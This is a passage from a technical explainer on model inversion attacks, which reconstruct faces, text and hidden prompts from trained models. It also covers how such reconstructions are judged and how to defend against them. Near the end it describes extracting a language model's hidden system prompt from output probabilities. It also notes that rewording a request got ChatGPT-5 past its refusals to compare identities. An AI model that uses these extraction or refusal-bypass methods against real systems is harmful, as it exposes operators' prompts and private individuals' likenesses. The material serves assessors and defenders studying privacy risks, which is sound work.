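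Fredrikson and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to identify people from the reconstructions. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs from the database, and either chose the matching person or said that the person was not there. The five photographs included the person the attack was trying to reconstruct in 80% of the tests. Another 10% of the tests were controls, which showed an ordinary photograph in place of a reconstruction. The line-up used photographs held back from training, so a correct match meant that the worker had recognised the person rather than a particular training picture. Three workers judged each line-up. Each earned 8 cents, plus a bonus of 5 cents for a correct answer.

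For the softmax model, 75% of all answers were correct, and workers identified the intended person in up to 87% of the line-ups that included that person. These figures were probably counted differently, because with the controls left out, an identification rate of 87% would give at least 77% overall, even if workers got every line-up without the intended person wrong. The 87% may be based on a majority vote, which counted a line-up as correct when at least two of the three workers were right. Fredrikson and colleagues also report nearly 95% for "skilled" workers, whom they defined as those who got at least 75% right over five or more tasks. Selecting workers by their scores was bound to produce a high figure, so the results for all workers are more reliable.

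All three models gave results at least twice as good as guessing among the six possible answers, which would be right about 17% of the time. A reconstruction could do that well while showing very little of the face. Suppose it shows only whether a person wears glasses, and 10 of the 40 people do. A worker who picks at random from the faces that match on glasses will find the right person 36% of the time when that person is in the line-up. The softmax result is far above this, so those reconstructions must have shown much more than one such feature. For the other two models, doing twice as well as guessing doesn't establish that the attack recovered a recognisable face.

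### Why the deeper models gave blurrier faces

The softmax reconstructions had sharp features. Those from the multilayer perceptron showed a faint outline of the same features, and those from the autoencoder were much blurrier. The two deeper models gave less clear reconstructions because they were harder to search. They were better at recognising people than the softmax model, so the blur doesn't mean that they had learned less about the faces.

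In softmax regression, each name has one fixed pattern of weights. In the multilayer perceptron, the slopes for the pixels combine the patterns of 3,000 units, and the combination changes as the image changes. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Secret Revealer* that even one hidden layer makes the problem non-convex, so the cost can have many separate dips, and a search that only moves downhill can get stuck in a poor one. Suppose one unit responds to Anna with glasses and another to Anna without them. Starting from a blank image, the search can adjust the pixels to suit both units at once and may produce a blend that resembles no actual photograph. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar outcome for other small networks, where searches from many random starting images mostly converged on similar blurry pictures, probably class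 averages.

The cost function may also have slowed the search. When the confidence in Anna is close to 0, the slope of 1 − p is small, so the pixels barely change. The logarithmic loss commonly used in training, −ln p, is 1/p times as steep, which is 40 times at a confidence of 1/40 and 1,000 times at 1/1,000. Zhang and colleagues used the logarithmic loss in their own attack.

### Estimating the gradient through queries

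A black-box attacker can run the same search by estimating the slopes one pixel at a time, if the interface returns precise confidence values. In the two-pixel example, brightening the left pixel from 0 to 0.001 raises the confidence from 0.500 to 0.501, so the slope is about 1. If the interface rounded to two decimals, the attacker would see no change, so rounding can defend against this version of the attack.

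Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that each gradient takes about two queries per pixel, as it would if the attacker tried every pixel slightly brighter and slightly darker. For an image of 10,304 pixels, that is 20,608 queries per step. On the softmax model, the black-box reconstructions looked identical to the white-box ones and took about a minute each. At 5.6 steps per face, that is roughly 115,000 queries at half a millisecond each, far faster than a web service would answer.

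For the two larger models, they estimated 50 to 80 days per face, based on 70 milliseconds per query. At that speed, a single step takes 24 minutes. Multiplying that by the average number of steps in the white-box attacks gives 52 days for the multilayer perceptron and 79 days for the autoencoder. The second number is especially rough, because a black-box attacker has no access to the hidden layer where the white-box search took place.

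These waiting times offer less protection than they seem to. The queries within a step don't depend on one another, so an attacker who could send 100 at a time would cut 52 days to about half a day. The number of queries is a better measure of the obstacle:

| Model | Queries per face | Cost at 50 cents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 115,000 | $58 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 64 million | $32,000 |
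| Stacked denoising autoencoder | 97 million | $49,000 |

The totals of 64 million queries and $32,000 apply only to an attacker who estimates the slope for every pixel at every step. Few attackers would pay that much for a blurry face, and the owner of a staff classifier should notice that many queries. An attacker can use fewer queries by stealing the model first and inverting the copy, or by using a search that doesn't work pixel by pixel.

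In *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting*, Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos (2023) attacked a convolutional network, a deeper type of image classifier, trained on the same 40 people. They adjusted 20 numbers that controlled an image generator trained on other people's faces, instead of 10,304 pixels. Their fastest method needed only 230 queries and 21 seconds per face. They repeated the 2015 line-up and reported that 73% of answers were correct overall, with an identification rate of up to 78%. That is close to the white-box result for softmax regression, but the evidence is weaker because the 22 participants judged only three reconstructions from each search method.

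MI-Face is therefore a poor test of a modern classifier. Zhang and colleagues ran it white-box on three deep face-recognition networks, and a separate classifier recognised the intended person in none of the reconstructions. The images were meaningless patterns, yet the target networks assigned them to the right names. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) cites MI-Face as the original white-box attack but uses image generators in its own tests. Later attacks succeeded against deep networks. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), a separate classifier recognised the intended person in 97% of reconstructions from an undefended 152-layer network.

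## Inverting deep networks

MI-Face failed on deep networks because the networks also give high confidence to many meaningless images. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and only a tiny fraction of their possible combinations look like a face. Training determines how a network responds to photographs but hardly constrains its response to other images. A search that can change any pixel will therefore usually find a meaningless pattern that scores well long before it finds a face. Later attacks avoid this by searching only among images that look like faces.

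### Searching with an image generator

Zhang and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, scores how real an image looks. The attacker trains both on public photographs, which don't have to be labeled with names or show anyone from the target model's training data. Once G is trained, most values of z produce a plausible face, and a small change in z produces a slightly different one.

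The attacker then keeps G and D fixed and searches for the z whose face the target model takes for Anna:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \big[\, -D(G(z)) \;-\; \lambda \ln p_{\text{Anna}}(G(z)) \,\big]$$

The term −D(G(z)) is low when the discriminator scores the face as realistic, which keeps the search away from values of z that give distorted images. The term −ln p, the logarithmic loss, is low when the target model gives a high probability that the face is Anna's. λ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 100, controls the balance between the two terms. They ran the search for 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest logarithmic loss.

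The attack needs white-box access because each step computes slopes backwards, from the confidence value through the target model to the image, and then through the generator to z. The attacker also uses the target model while training the generator. An extra term rewards the generator when different values of z produce images that cause different responses in the target model's inner layers. If all the generated faces caused the same responses, changing z would not change the confidence value, and the search could not make progress.

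A two-pixel image shows what the generator contributes. Suppose z is a single number, and raising it brightens both pixels equally. At some point in the search, the slope of the confidence is 3 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. MI-Face would brighten the left pixel and darken the right. That change is the sum of (1, 1), which brightens both pixels equally, and (2, −2), which the generator cannot produce, so the new search follows only (1, 1).

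*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the gradient survives this filtering in real attacks. The score is 1 if the generator can follow the whole gradient and 0 if it can follow none of it. A random direction scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of inputs to the generator and d is the number of values in the image. With 100 inputs and 12,288 values, that is 0.09. The gradients of ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher than random directions, so nearly all of what MI-Face followed was noise as far as faces were concerned.

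Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on networks trained with 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA collection. They trained the generator on CelebA photographs of other people. The evaluator recognised the intended person in 28% of reconstructions from VGG16, a 16-layer network, 44% from a 152-layer network, and 46% from face.evoLVe, then a state-of-the-art face recogniser. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. A generator used without the target model scored 0%, so the likenesses must have come from the target models.

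They also gave the attacker a photograph with the middle of the face blacked out. Attack accuracy rose to between 78% and 82%, but it was 34% when the attacker filled the gap using public data alone, so the target models accounted for 44 to 48 points. With a tenth as many people in the public data, accuracy fell by 6 or 7 points. With a different collection of public photographs, it fell to between 48% and 56%, and aligning and cropping those photographs raised it to between 66% and 70%. The baseline scores printed beside these results match those from the blacked-out test, so the results probably come from that easier task.

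The better recognisers were easier to invert, which supports the view that the blur in the 2015 reconstructions came from a poor search. Zhang and colleagues also proved that if one model depends more than another on the sensitive part of an input to predict the label, an ideal attacker can learn more about that part from the first model. This suggests that an owner cannot assume a better classifier is safer, although the theorem doesn't predict how well any particular search will do.

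### Fitting the generator to the target model

In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), Chen, Kahla and colleagues asked whether the remaining failures occurred because deep networks remember little about faces or because the attack was weak. They kept the same access and the same kind of public data, but made two changes.

They first ran every public photograph through the target model, which might give a stranger's photograph a confidence of 0.3 for Anna and 0.1 for Boris. The discriminator then had to predict these values as well as spot fakes, which pushed the generator to keep the features that the target model uses to tell people apart. They also searched for a range of z instead of a single value. The search adjusts an average, μ, and a spread, σ, so that most values drawn from that range produce a face the target model classifies as Anna. The attacker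 gets many pictures of her, with different poses and expressions.

On face.evoLVe, attack accuracy rose from 31% to 81%. The attack that scored 31% had scored 46% in Zhang and colleagues' own test, probably because they kept the best of five reconstructions, while Chen and colleagues averaged over five. On VGG16, the old attack scored 21%. The changes to the generator alone raised accuracy to 43%, the range of z alone raised it to 47%, and both together raised it to 72%.

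A test with handwritten digits shows why the generator matters. The target model was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and the public images showed only 5 to 9. When the old attack was used to reconstruct a 0, it tended to produce a 6, which the target model classified as a 0 because it had not been trained on any 6s. The old attack was right 8% of the time and the new one 68%.

To get these better results, the attacker has to train a new generator for every target model. The attack also still depended on the choice of public photographs. Against VGG16, its success rate dropped from 72% to 36% with faces from Flickr and to 13% with a collection of low-resolution celebrity pictures. But an attacker who had three different networks trained on the same private photographs could attack them together and reach 95%. A company that releases several versions of a model should therefore assess them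 together.

### One generator for many targets

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, removed the need to train a generator. They downloaded StyleGAN2, a generator already trained on 70,000 Flickr portraits, and used it against many target models. The attack still needs white-box access, and the attacker must know roughly how the private photographs are cropped.

1. Generate about 2,000 random faces and keep the 200 in which the target model has most confidence for Anna.
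2. Adjust each face to raise that confidence, cropping the image at random at every step so that the result doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.
3. Crop and resize each result in 100 random ways, and keep the 50 faces whose average confidence stays highest.

The last step matters because the target model gives nearly all the results a confidence close to 1, including bad ones. For some misleading faces, the average confidence fell almost to 0 after cropping. The attacker needs no private photographs for this check. Without the check, the attack's accuracy against one 101-layer network fell from 94% to 80%.

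Struppek and colleagues also replaced the logarithmic loss, because its slope approaches zero as confidence rises. The slope with respect to Anna's total, $z_{\text{Anna}}$ in the softmax formula, is p − 1, which is −0.9 at a confidence of 0.1 but only −0.01 at 0.99. A deep network can give high confidence early in the search, so the search nearly stops while the face still resembles its random starting point.

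Their replacement divides the totals for all names by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a list u. It then measures how far u is from the ideal answer v, which is 0.9999 for Anna and 0 for everyone else. The measure is the Poincaré distance, which comes from hyperbolic geometry:

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

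If three people's totals are 8, 1 and 1, the confidence in the first is already 0.998 and the logarithmic loss is 0.0018, so that loss can barely fall further. Raising the first total to 18 still lowers the Poincaré distance from 8.17 to 7.39, so the search keeps changing the face. Against the 101-layer network, the attack scored 94% with the Poincaré loss and 76% with the logarithmic one. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) describes the same problem and proposes a max-margin loss, whose gradients stayed steadier than those of the Poincaré loss in its tests.

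The private photographs in that test showed 530 actors from the FaceScrub collection. The attack's accuracy against the same network fell to 75% when the generator was trained on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art at the Metropolitan Museum.

### Searching inside the generator

A generator trained on paintings may have no z that gives an accurate picture of Anna. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* with an attack called IF-GMI, which changes the image partway through its construction. StyleGAN2 builds an image in a series of blocks. The early blocks mostly set the pose and the shape of the face, and later ones add details. IF-GMI first searches as Plug & Play does. It then adjusts the numbers that the first block passes to the second, then those the second passes to the third, and so on. This lets the search reach faces that no z would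 produce. The attack also limits how far each set of numbers may move, which is meant to keep the images realistic.

Access and public data are the same as for Plug & Play. Qiu and colleagues compared the attacks on one 18-layer network trained on FaceScrub:

| Attack | Generator trained on Flickr portraits | Generator trained on art |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 13% | 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 13% | 0.3% |
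| Struppek and colleagues | 96% | 63% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 98% | 95% |

The two older attacks were designed for 64-by-64-pixel images, and Qiu and colleagues had to extend the attacks' generators to 256 by 256, which may have made the attacks less effective. The comparison with Plug & Play is fairer, and it shows that searching inside the generator helps most when the public images are unsuitable. In a separate test, the limit on movement barely changed accuracy (94.5% without it and 94.7% with it), although Qiu and colleagues call it necessary.

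*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) still calls IF-GMI the state of the art for high-resolution images. It also describes PPDG, a 2024 alternative based on the same observation that a fixed generator rarely produces anyone resembling the private people. PPDG therefore retrains the generator partway through the attack, using promising reconstructions in place of the private photographs.

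Other recent gains have come from better searching. Peng and colleagues make several slightly altered copies of the current image, compute the gradient for each and average them. Averaging tends to cancel out noise and reinforce the directions that lead to a better face. The change needs no extra training, and they report that it consistently improved the leading attacks. They also proposed that a model is easier to invert when its gradients follow the generator's faces more closely. Smith and colleagues tested this on 48 models and found a weak relationship in the expected direction.

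Smith and colleagues changed only the loss and the step size of Plug & Play. Their loss sets the ideal confidence in Anna at about 1.05, which no softmax can reach, so its slope is still about −0.05 when the confidence is almost 1. They also made the steps ten times larger. On undefended 152-layer networks, accuracy rose from 82% to 97% for FaceScrub and from 46% to 70% for CelebA. These tests combined both changes, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. On a few other models, the plain logarithmic loss with larger steps did best, so the Poincaré loss had been an improvement at the 2022 settings but not necessarily the best choice.

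Scores from different studies should not be combined into one ranking. Struppek and colleagues reported 81% for Plug & Play on a 152-layer CelebA network, while Smith and colleagues got 46% with nominally the same attack and design. An assessor should rerun the older attack on the model being assessed and compare the newer attack's score with that result. The next section discusses whether the evaluator's verdicts can be trusted.

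High confidence is a better guide in these searches than it was for MI-Face. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) tracked an attack on an undefended network and found that the reconstructed faces got steadily closer to the person's real photographs as the network's confidence rose.

### Inverting a model through queries

All these attacks require the target model's parameters. An attacker who has only confidence values can still search over z by trial and error. The black-box version of the MIRROR attack, for example, uses a genetic algorithm that repeatedly keeps the best-scoring faces, then mixes and alters them. According to *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this attack needs 100,000 queries to get started and another 20,000 for each person. At a tenth of a cent per query, a typical price for commercial face recognition, the first face costs $120.

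Li and colleagues cut this to 3,500 queries, or $3.50, with an attack called SMILE. The attacker queries the target model with 2,500 generated faces and uses the answers to train a copy. The attacker then runs white-box inversion on the copy to get a rough likeness, and refines it with about 1,000 more queries to the target model. Reconstructing 50 people takes 52,500 queries in total, compared with 1.1 million for MIRROR. Li and colleagues report that SMILE also gave better reconstructions.

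Building the copy was the hard part. When Li and colleagues ran 20,000 generated faces through a network trained on 8,631 people, the network assigned no faces to 66% of those people. Generating more faces hardly helped, since the network assigned most of the new ones to people who already had plenty. SMILE therefore starts from a face-recognition network that others have trained on different people, retrains only its last two layers, and uses methods designed for data with many rare classes. The attacker needs that network as well as a generator, but can download both for free.

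Gradient-based attacks can fail even with white-box access. In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026), one such attack got no usable gradient from palm-recognition networks whose parameters had been rounded to 8-bit integers. An assessor who sees such a failure should try a query-based attack before concluding that the model reveals nothing.

### When the interface returns only a name

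If the interface returns only the label "Anna", small changes to most images don't change the output. The label changes only at the boundary between Anna and someone else, so label-only attacks search for that boundary.

Mostafa Kahla and colleagues published an attack of this kind, called boundary repulsion, in 2022, and *PPO-MI* (2025) summarises its main idea. The attacker generates faces until the target model labels one of them "Anna", and then tests points on a small sphere around that face's z. Suppose z has two numbers and the attacker tries four directions. Right, up and down still give "Anna", but left gives "Boris". The boundary must be close on the left, so the attacker moves right. Once every point on the sphere gives "Anna", the attacker makes the sphere larger and repeats. The search ends deep inside Anna's region, where faces are likely to be typical of her. *Robust Privacy*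 (2026) points out that this attack, like attacks on confidence values, works because small changes to the input produce visible changes in the output.

This method needs a starting face that already has the right label. Li and colleagues' count suggests that finding one can be hard when there are many classes, since two thirds of the people in their network were assigned none of the 20,000 faces. It should be much easier for a staff classifier with 40 names.

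*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) describes an attacker who uses the returned labels to train substitute models and then inverts those with white-box methods. Hiding the target model's confidence values doesn't prevent this, because the substitutes produce their own.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, estimate the missing confidence value directly. The attacker collects other photographs of Anna, adds random noise with standard deviation σ and counts how often the target model gets the name wrong. If this error rate is μ, the distance to the boundary is roughly

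$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and an error rate of 16%, the distance is about 0.5. The attacker also trains a simple linear model to separate Anna from other people, and uses the length of its list of weights, say 3, to turn the distance into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5 × 3)), or 0.82. For a classifier with ten names, the other nine share the remaining 0.18 equally. A separate network then turns the ten values into a picture.

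Ye and colleagues describe this as the attack that requires the least information. It does require the least from the target model, but the attacker must already have photographs of the person, even if only in profile. Much of the likeness could come from those photographs, so a fair test would compare the result with what the attacker could reconstruct from them without querying the target model.

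### Recovering the input behind one output

An attacker might also want to recover a particular photograph instead of a general likeness. For example, if the staff classifier logs its 40 confidence values for every visitor and the log leaks, an attacker may want to reconstruct the photograph taken at 9:04 one morning. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, distinguish this task from reconstructing a typical member of a class.

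The usual method is to train an inverse network, A, which turns confidence values back into images. The attacker queries the target model T with many photographs and records the confidence values for each. Training then adjusts A to minimise the average difference between each photograph and its reconstruction:

$$\min_A\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \lVert A(T(x)) - x\rVert^2$$

After that, one pass through A turns any line of the log into a picture. The attacker needs black-box access to a model that returns confidence values, suitable photographs to train on, and the leaked output.

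The picture can contain only what the output preserves. If a pixel is black in half the photographs that give the same confidence values and white in the other half, the network returns grey, which minimises the squared error. If the log stores only names, every visit by Anna produces the same entry, so A can produce only one picture for all of them and is again reconstructing a class. Forty precise values may also capture some information about the pose, the lighting and the visitor's resemblance to each colleague.

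In a 2025 attack by Ye and colleagues, the attacker asks a commercial image generator such as DALL-E for examples of each class instead of collecting photographs, adds noisy versions of them, discards those to which the target model responds unusually, and trains on the rest. Ye and colleagues report results comparable to those of white-box attacks that use the real training data. However, the attacker must know what each class means, and if a class is an unknown employee called Anna, the generator will produce pictures of someone else.

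Many face-recognition systems turn each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two photographs of the same person. They compare it with stored embeddings instead of returning confidence values for a fixed list of people. The stored embeddings, also called templates, can leak from a database. *LBFTI* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions that the attacker has one leaked embedding and black-box access to the system that made it. The attacker again collects pairs of photographs and embeddings and trains an inverse network on them.

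According to *CLIP-FTI* (2025), early inverse networks produced blurry faces even with white-box access, and quality improved once the networks learned to produce inputs for StyleGAN instead of pixels. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) trains one inverse network for several types of embedding by querying one system of each type, and the network is meant to work on systems that were never queried.

An attacker with white-box access can skip this training. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) describes DiffMI, a 2025 attack that uses a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The attacker generates 1,000 faces, keeps the tenth or so that pass quality checks, and picks the three whose embeddings are most similar to the leaked one. Up to 100 rounds of small adjustments then bring the embedding closer. The search stops early if the similarity reaches 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.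 The resulting face may pass the system's own check as the person, which is a security risk as well as a privacy one.

### Recovering sentences and prompts

Search services store embeddings of text too, so that they can find passages with similar meanings. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues showed that a method called vec2text can recover text from its embedding. One network guesses the text from a leaked embedding. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding service, and a second network compares the two embeddings and revises the guess. After repeated rounds, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word, though longer passages are harder to recover exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. The attacker needs the embeddings and black-box access to the model that produced them.

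Inverting a language model's answers can expose a hidden prompt, such as the instructions a company puts before every customer's question. Morris and colleagues did this in *Language Model Inversion*, also published in 2023. The prompt influences the probability of every possible next token, including those the model is very unlikely to choose. The model they attacked, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, assigns a probability to each of 32,000 tokens. They trained a network to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities, and it recovered 27% of prompts exactly.

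Few services return all those probabilities, but some have let customers add a bias to a chosen token's score. If a token becomes the top choice only after a bias of 3.2, its log probability is 3.2 below that of the usual top choice. An attacker can find this threshold with a series of queries and repeat the process for every token, which is slow but requires no access to the parameters.

A 2025 successor by Murtaza Nazir and colleagues uses the probabilities at many positions in the answer instead of only the first. This would normally be too much data for an inverse network, but a language model computes all its probabilities from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so the attacker can compress the probabilities without losing information. Exact recovery rose from 17% to 60% on one of their test sets. A 2024 method by Collin Zhang and colleagues infers the prompt from the text of many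 answers, without using probabilities.

*Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, finds that reconstructions of images, text and graphs all get better as the attacker's generator improves and as the interface reveals more. Of the two, the model's owner controls only the interface, so a model that resisted inversion when it was released may be vulnerable to an attacker with a newer generator.

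## Judging a reconstruction and testing a defence

An attack accuracy of 95% depends on the target model, how well the attack searched, and how the reconstructed faces were judged. Recent studies have found large errors in both the search and the judging, which puts many published comparisons of defences in doubt.

### What a likeness shows about the training data

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Reza Shokri and three co-authors warned that model inversion "does not produce an actual member of the model's training dataset". It extracts features that characterise a class, hence the objection that it yields only an average. That objection is decisive for classes that mix many people or things.

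The objection is much weaker when each class is one person. Averaging Anna's seven photographs blurs what differs between them, such as her expression, but keeps the face they share, which is what the attacker wanted. The objection still limits what a reconstruction proves. A likeness of Anna is no evidence that the company used a particular photograph of her, and details such as earrings may come from the attacker's image generator.

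*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* shows that the attack can work even when a network has seen very little of each training photograph. The researchers deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each training photograph and trained a 152-layer network on the rest. The network still identified the person in 91.0% of new photographs, and the Plug & Play attack reached an accuracy of 59.2% against it. The attack reached 63.4% against an ordinary network whose training they stopped early, at 91.7% correct. Most of the pixels in the reconstructions cannot have come from the training photographs, since the network never received them. The network provided information about what distinguishes each person, and the generator filled in the rest.

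The same team also shuffled the names on the training photographs. The network memorised 99.6% of the false labels, but the attack failed, and its images were much further from the private photographs than usual. The researchers take this as evidence that memorisation does not cause leakage, but the test supports a narrower conclusion, because each shuffled class mixed many people and there was no single face to find. This network would look safe on an inversion test but do very badly on a membership inference test. Anyone who had a photograph and its false label could check whether the network returned that label, which it did for nearly all training photographs and almost no others.

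### Scoring by a second classifier

Researchers cannot use the target model to judge the reconstructions, because the attack searched for images that this model labels "Anna". Most studies therefore follow Zhang and colleagues and use a separate evaluator model trained on the same private photographs. A reconstruction counts as a success if the evaluator's top label for it is "Anna". However, two networks trained on the same photographs for the same task can make the same mistakes.

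Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, compared the evaluator with a judge that had a different kind of training. They gave Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 a reconstruction and four real photographs of the intended person, and asked whether all of them showed the same individual. The instructions told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Judging 71,880 images cost about $21. Here are five of the 27 set-ups they tested:

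| Attack | Target network and private photographs | Generator's training images | Evaluator | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | 18 layers, FaceScrub | Flickr portraits | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | 18 layers, FaceScrub | Flickr portraits | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | 18 layers, FaceScrub | Art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 layers, CelebA | Other CelebA people | 73.1% | 69.5% |
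| Pseudo-label attack | 16 layers, CelebA | Other CelebA people | 98.7% | 73.7% |

No attack on faces scored above 80% with Gemini. Ho and colleagues also report false-positive rates of up to 99%. This rate is the share of failed reconstructions that the evaluator accepts, not the share of its acceptances that are wrong. For 1,000 Plug & Play images in the top row, Gemini would accept 284 and reject 716. The evaluator would accept about 268 of the 284 and 645 of the 716, so its false-positive rate is 90%, while 71% of its acceptances are false. More worryingly, it accepts good and bad images at nearly the same rate, so its verdict on a single image is almost no help in predicting whether Gemini would find a likeness.

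These results change some of the rankings from earlier studies. IF-GMI's great advantage was that it worked with a generator trained on art, but Gemini rejected nearly all of those images, some possibly because they looked painted. On the 16-layer CelebA network, the evaluator scored the white-box pseudo-label attack 18 points above boundary repulsion, which uses only labels. Gemini scored them almost equally, at 73.7% and 72.9%. Hiding confidence values may therefore protect people less than the older scores suggested.

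Ho and colleagues explain the false positives by linking them to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a classifier go wrong. The familiar kind is an image altered imperceptibly so that the classifier labels it differently. In the less familiar kind, called Type I, the image changes so much that it no longer shows the same thing, but the classifier gives it the same label. A failed reconstruction of Anna that the target model still labels "Anna" fits the Type I definition. Patterns that cause one network to misclassify an image often have the same effect on another network trained on similar data, so the evaluator can mislabel the reconstruction too.

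To test this, they collected the Plug & Play reconstructions that Gemini had rejected and an equal number of ordinary Flickr portraits, each labelled with a random FaceScrub name. The evaluator accepted 89% of the rejected reconstructions and 0.9% of the portraits. The gap is large, but the choice of control favours their explanation, because a random stranger is unlikely to resemble the named person, whereas a failed reconstruction may still have the right hair, age and face shape. Photographs of real lookalikes would have been a better control.

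### How far to trust the new judge

On real photographs, Gemini answered yes for 93.8% of pairs that showed the same person and 4.4% of pairs that did not. For reconstructions, four people judged each of 300 images, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini answered yes for 95.2% of the reconstructions that people had accepted, but also for 22.9% of those they had rejected. Dropping the disputed images probably made Gemini look more accurate than it was.

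Those errors matter most when an attack seldom succeeds. If a judge accepts a share $t$ of true likenesses and a share $f$ of false ones, and accepts a share $a$ of all reconstructions, the share of true likenesses is

$$s = \frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

For the 28.4% in the top row of the table, $s$ is 27% using the error rates from real photographs and 8% using those from reconstructions. The reconstruction rates were pooled from ten set-ups and may not suit this one, so 8% isn't a reliable estimate either. The difference between the two estimates shows why an assessor should measure a judge's errors on reconstructions from the attack in question.

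In another comparison with human verdicts, Ho and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 15% for Gemini and 44% for the standard evaluator. They do not explain why Gemini's rate differs from the 22.9% above. The 44% is also well below the 70% to 95% they found for most attacks on FaceScrub when they used Gemini's verdicts as the reference. The standard evaluator clearly overstates success, but the size of the overstatement is still uncertain.

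A model used as a judge may also refuse to answer. ChatGPT-5 refused for nearly 80% of the pairs. When Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity from the request, refusals fell below 2% and ChatGPT-5 did about as well as Gemini. An assessor must count refusals separately, because counting them as "no" would make any model under test look private.

### Defences at the interface

The simplest defence is to return less precise confidence values. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded them to steps of 0.05, their black-box attack no longer produced a recognisable face, probably because changing one pixel altered the confidence too little to show after rounding.

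An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by making larger changes to the image. In the earlier two-pixel example, brightening the left pixel by 0.1 raises the confidence from 0.50 to 0.599. The interface reports 0.60, and the attacker still gets the correct slope of 1. On a real photograph, an attacker can change thousands of pixels together, as generator-based attacks do. Rounding also leaves the name unchanged, so it cannot stop label-only attacks. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that owners could avoid inversion attacks with almost no loss of usefulness to users. That conclusion applies only to attacks that don't account for the rounding.

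The defence in *Robust Privacy*, from 2026, does address label-only attacks. For each query, the service makes N copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the commonest label. This is called randomised smoothing. If the commonest label has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other label at most $p_B$, the answer is the same for every image within a distance

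$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. With σ = 0.1, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, R is 0.13. Someone who sees only the label cannot tell which image within that distance produced it. The service has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small chance of failure, which the researchers set at 1%.

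They tested the defence with boundary repulsion on a CelebA classifier. Without smoothing, the attack succeeded for 73% of people. With 100 noisy copies per query, the results were:

| Noise σ | Classifier accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

At σ = 0.1, attack success fell to 4%. With a cruder defence, which sometimes returned a random wrong name, attack success was still 71% at 95.4% accuracy.

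CelebA classifiers in other studies usually classify about 75% to 90% of new photographs correctly, so an accuracy of 100% suggests that the 1,000 test images included training photographs. If so, the defence may reduce accuracy by more than the table shows.

The certified distance R is also tiny, only 0.17 at σ = 0.1 even if all 100 copies agree. Spread over the 12,288 values in a 64-by-64 colour image, that is a change of 0.0015 in each, less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Boundary repulsion compares whole generated faces, which presumably differ by much more, so the guarantee can't explain the fall to 4%. The service also did not check the guarantee during this test, because it returned a label for every query.

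Smoothing probably disrupted the search in some other way, and an attacker might get round that by testing points further apart. The researchers tried only one attack, with its recommended settings. They also found that smoothing did little to stop an attacker from training a copy on the returned labels, although a less accurate target gave a less accurate copy. The attacker could then invert the copy, which has no smoothing.

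For attribute inference, the guarantee has a clearer meaning but comes with a large loss of accuracy. The researchers trained a classifier to mark people as high-risk patients and assumed that an attacker knew everything about a person except their age. Without protection, a "high-risk" label was typically compatible with a 23.5-year range of ages. The strongest smoothing widened this range to 30 years and cut the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 84%. Smoothing protects the person in the query, who need not be in the training data.

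### Defences in training

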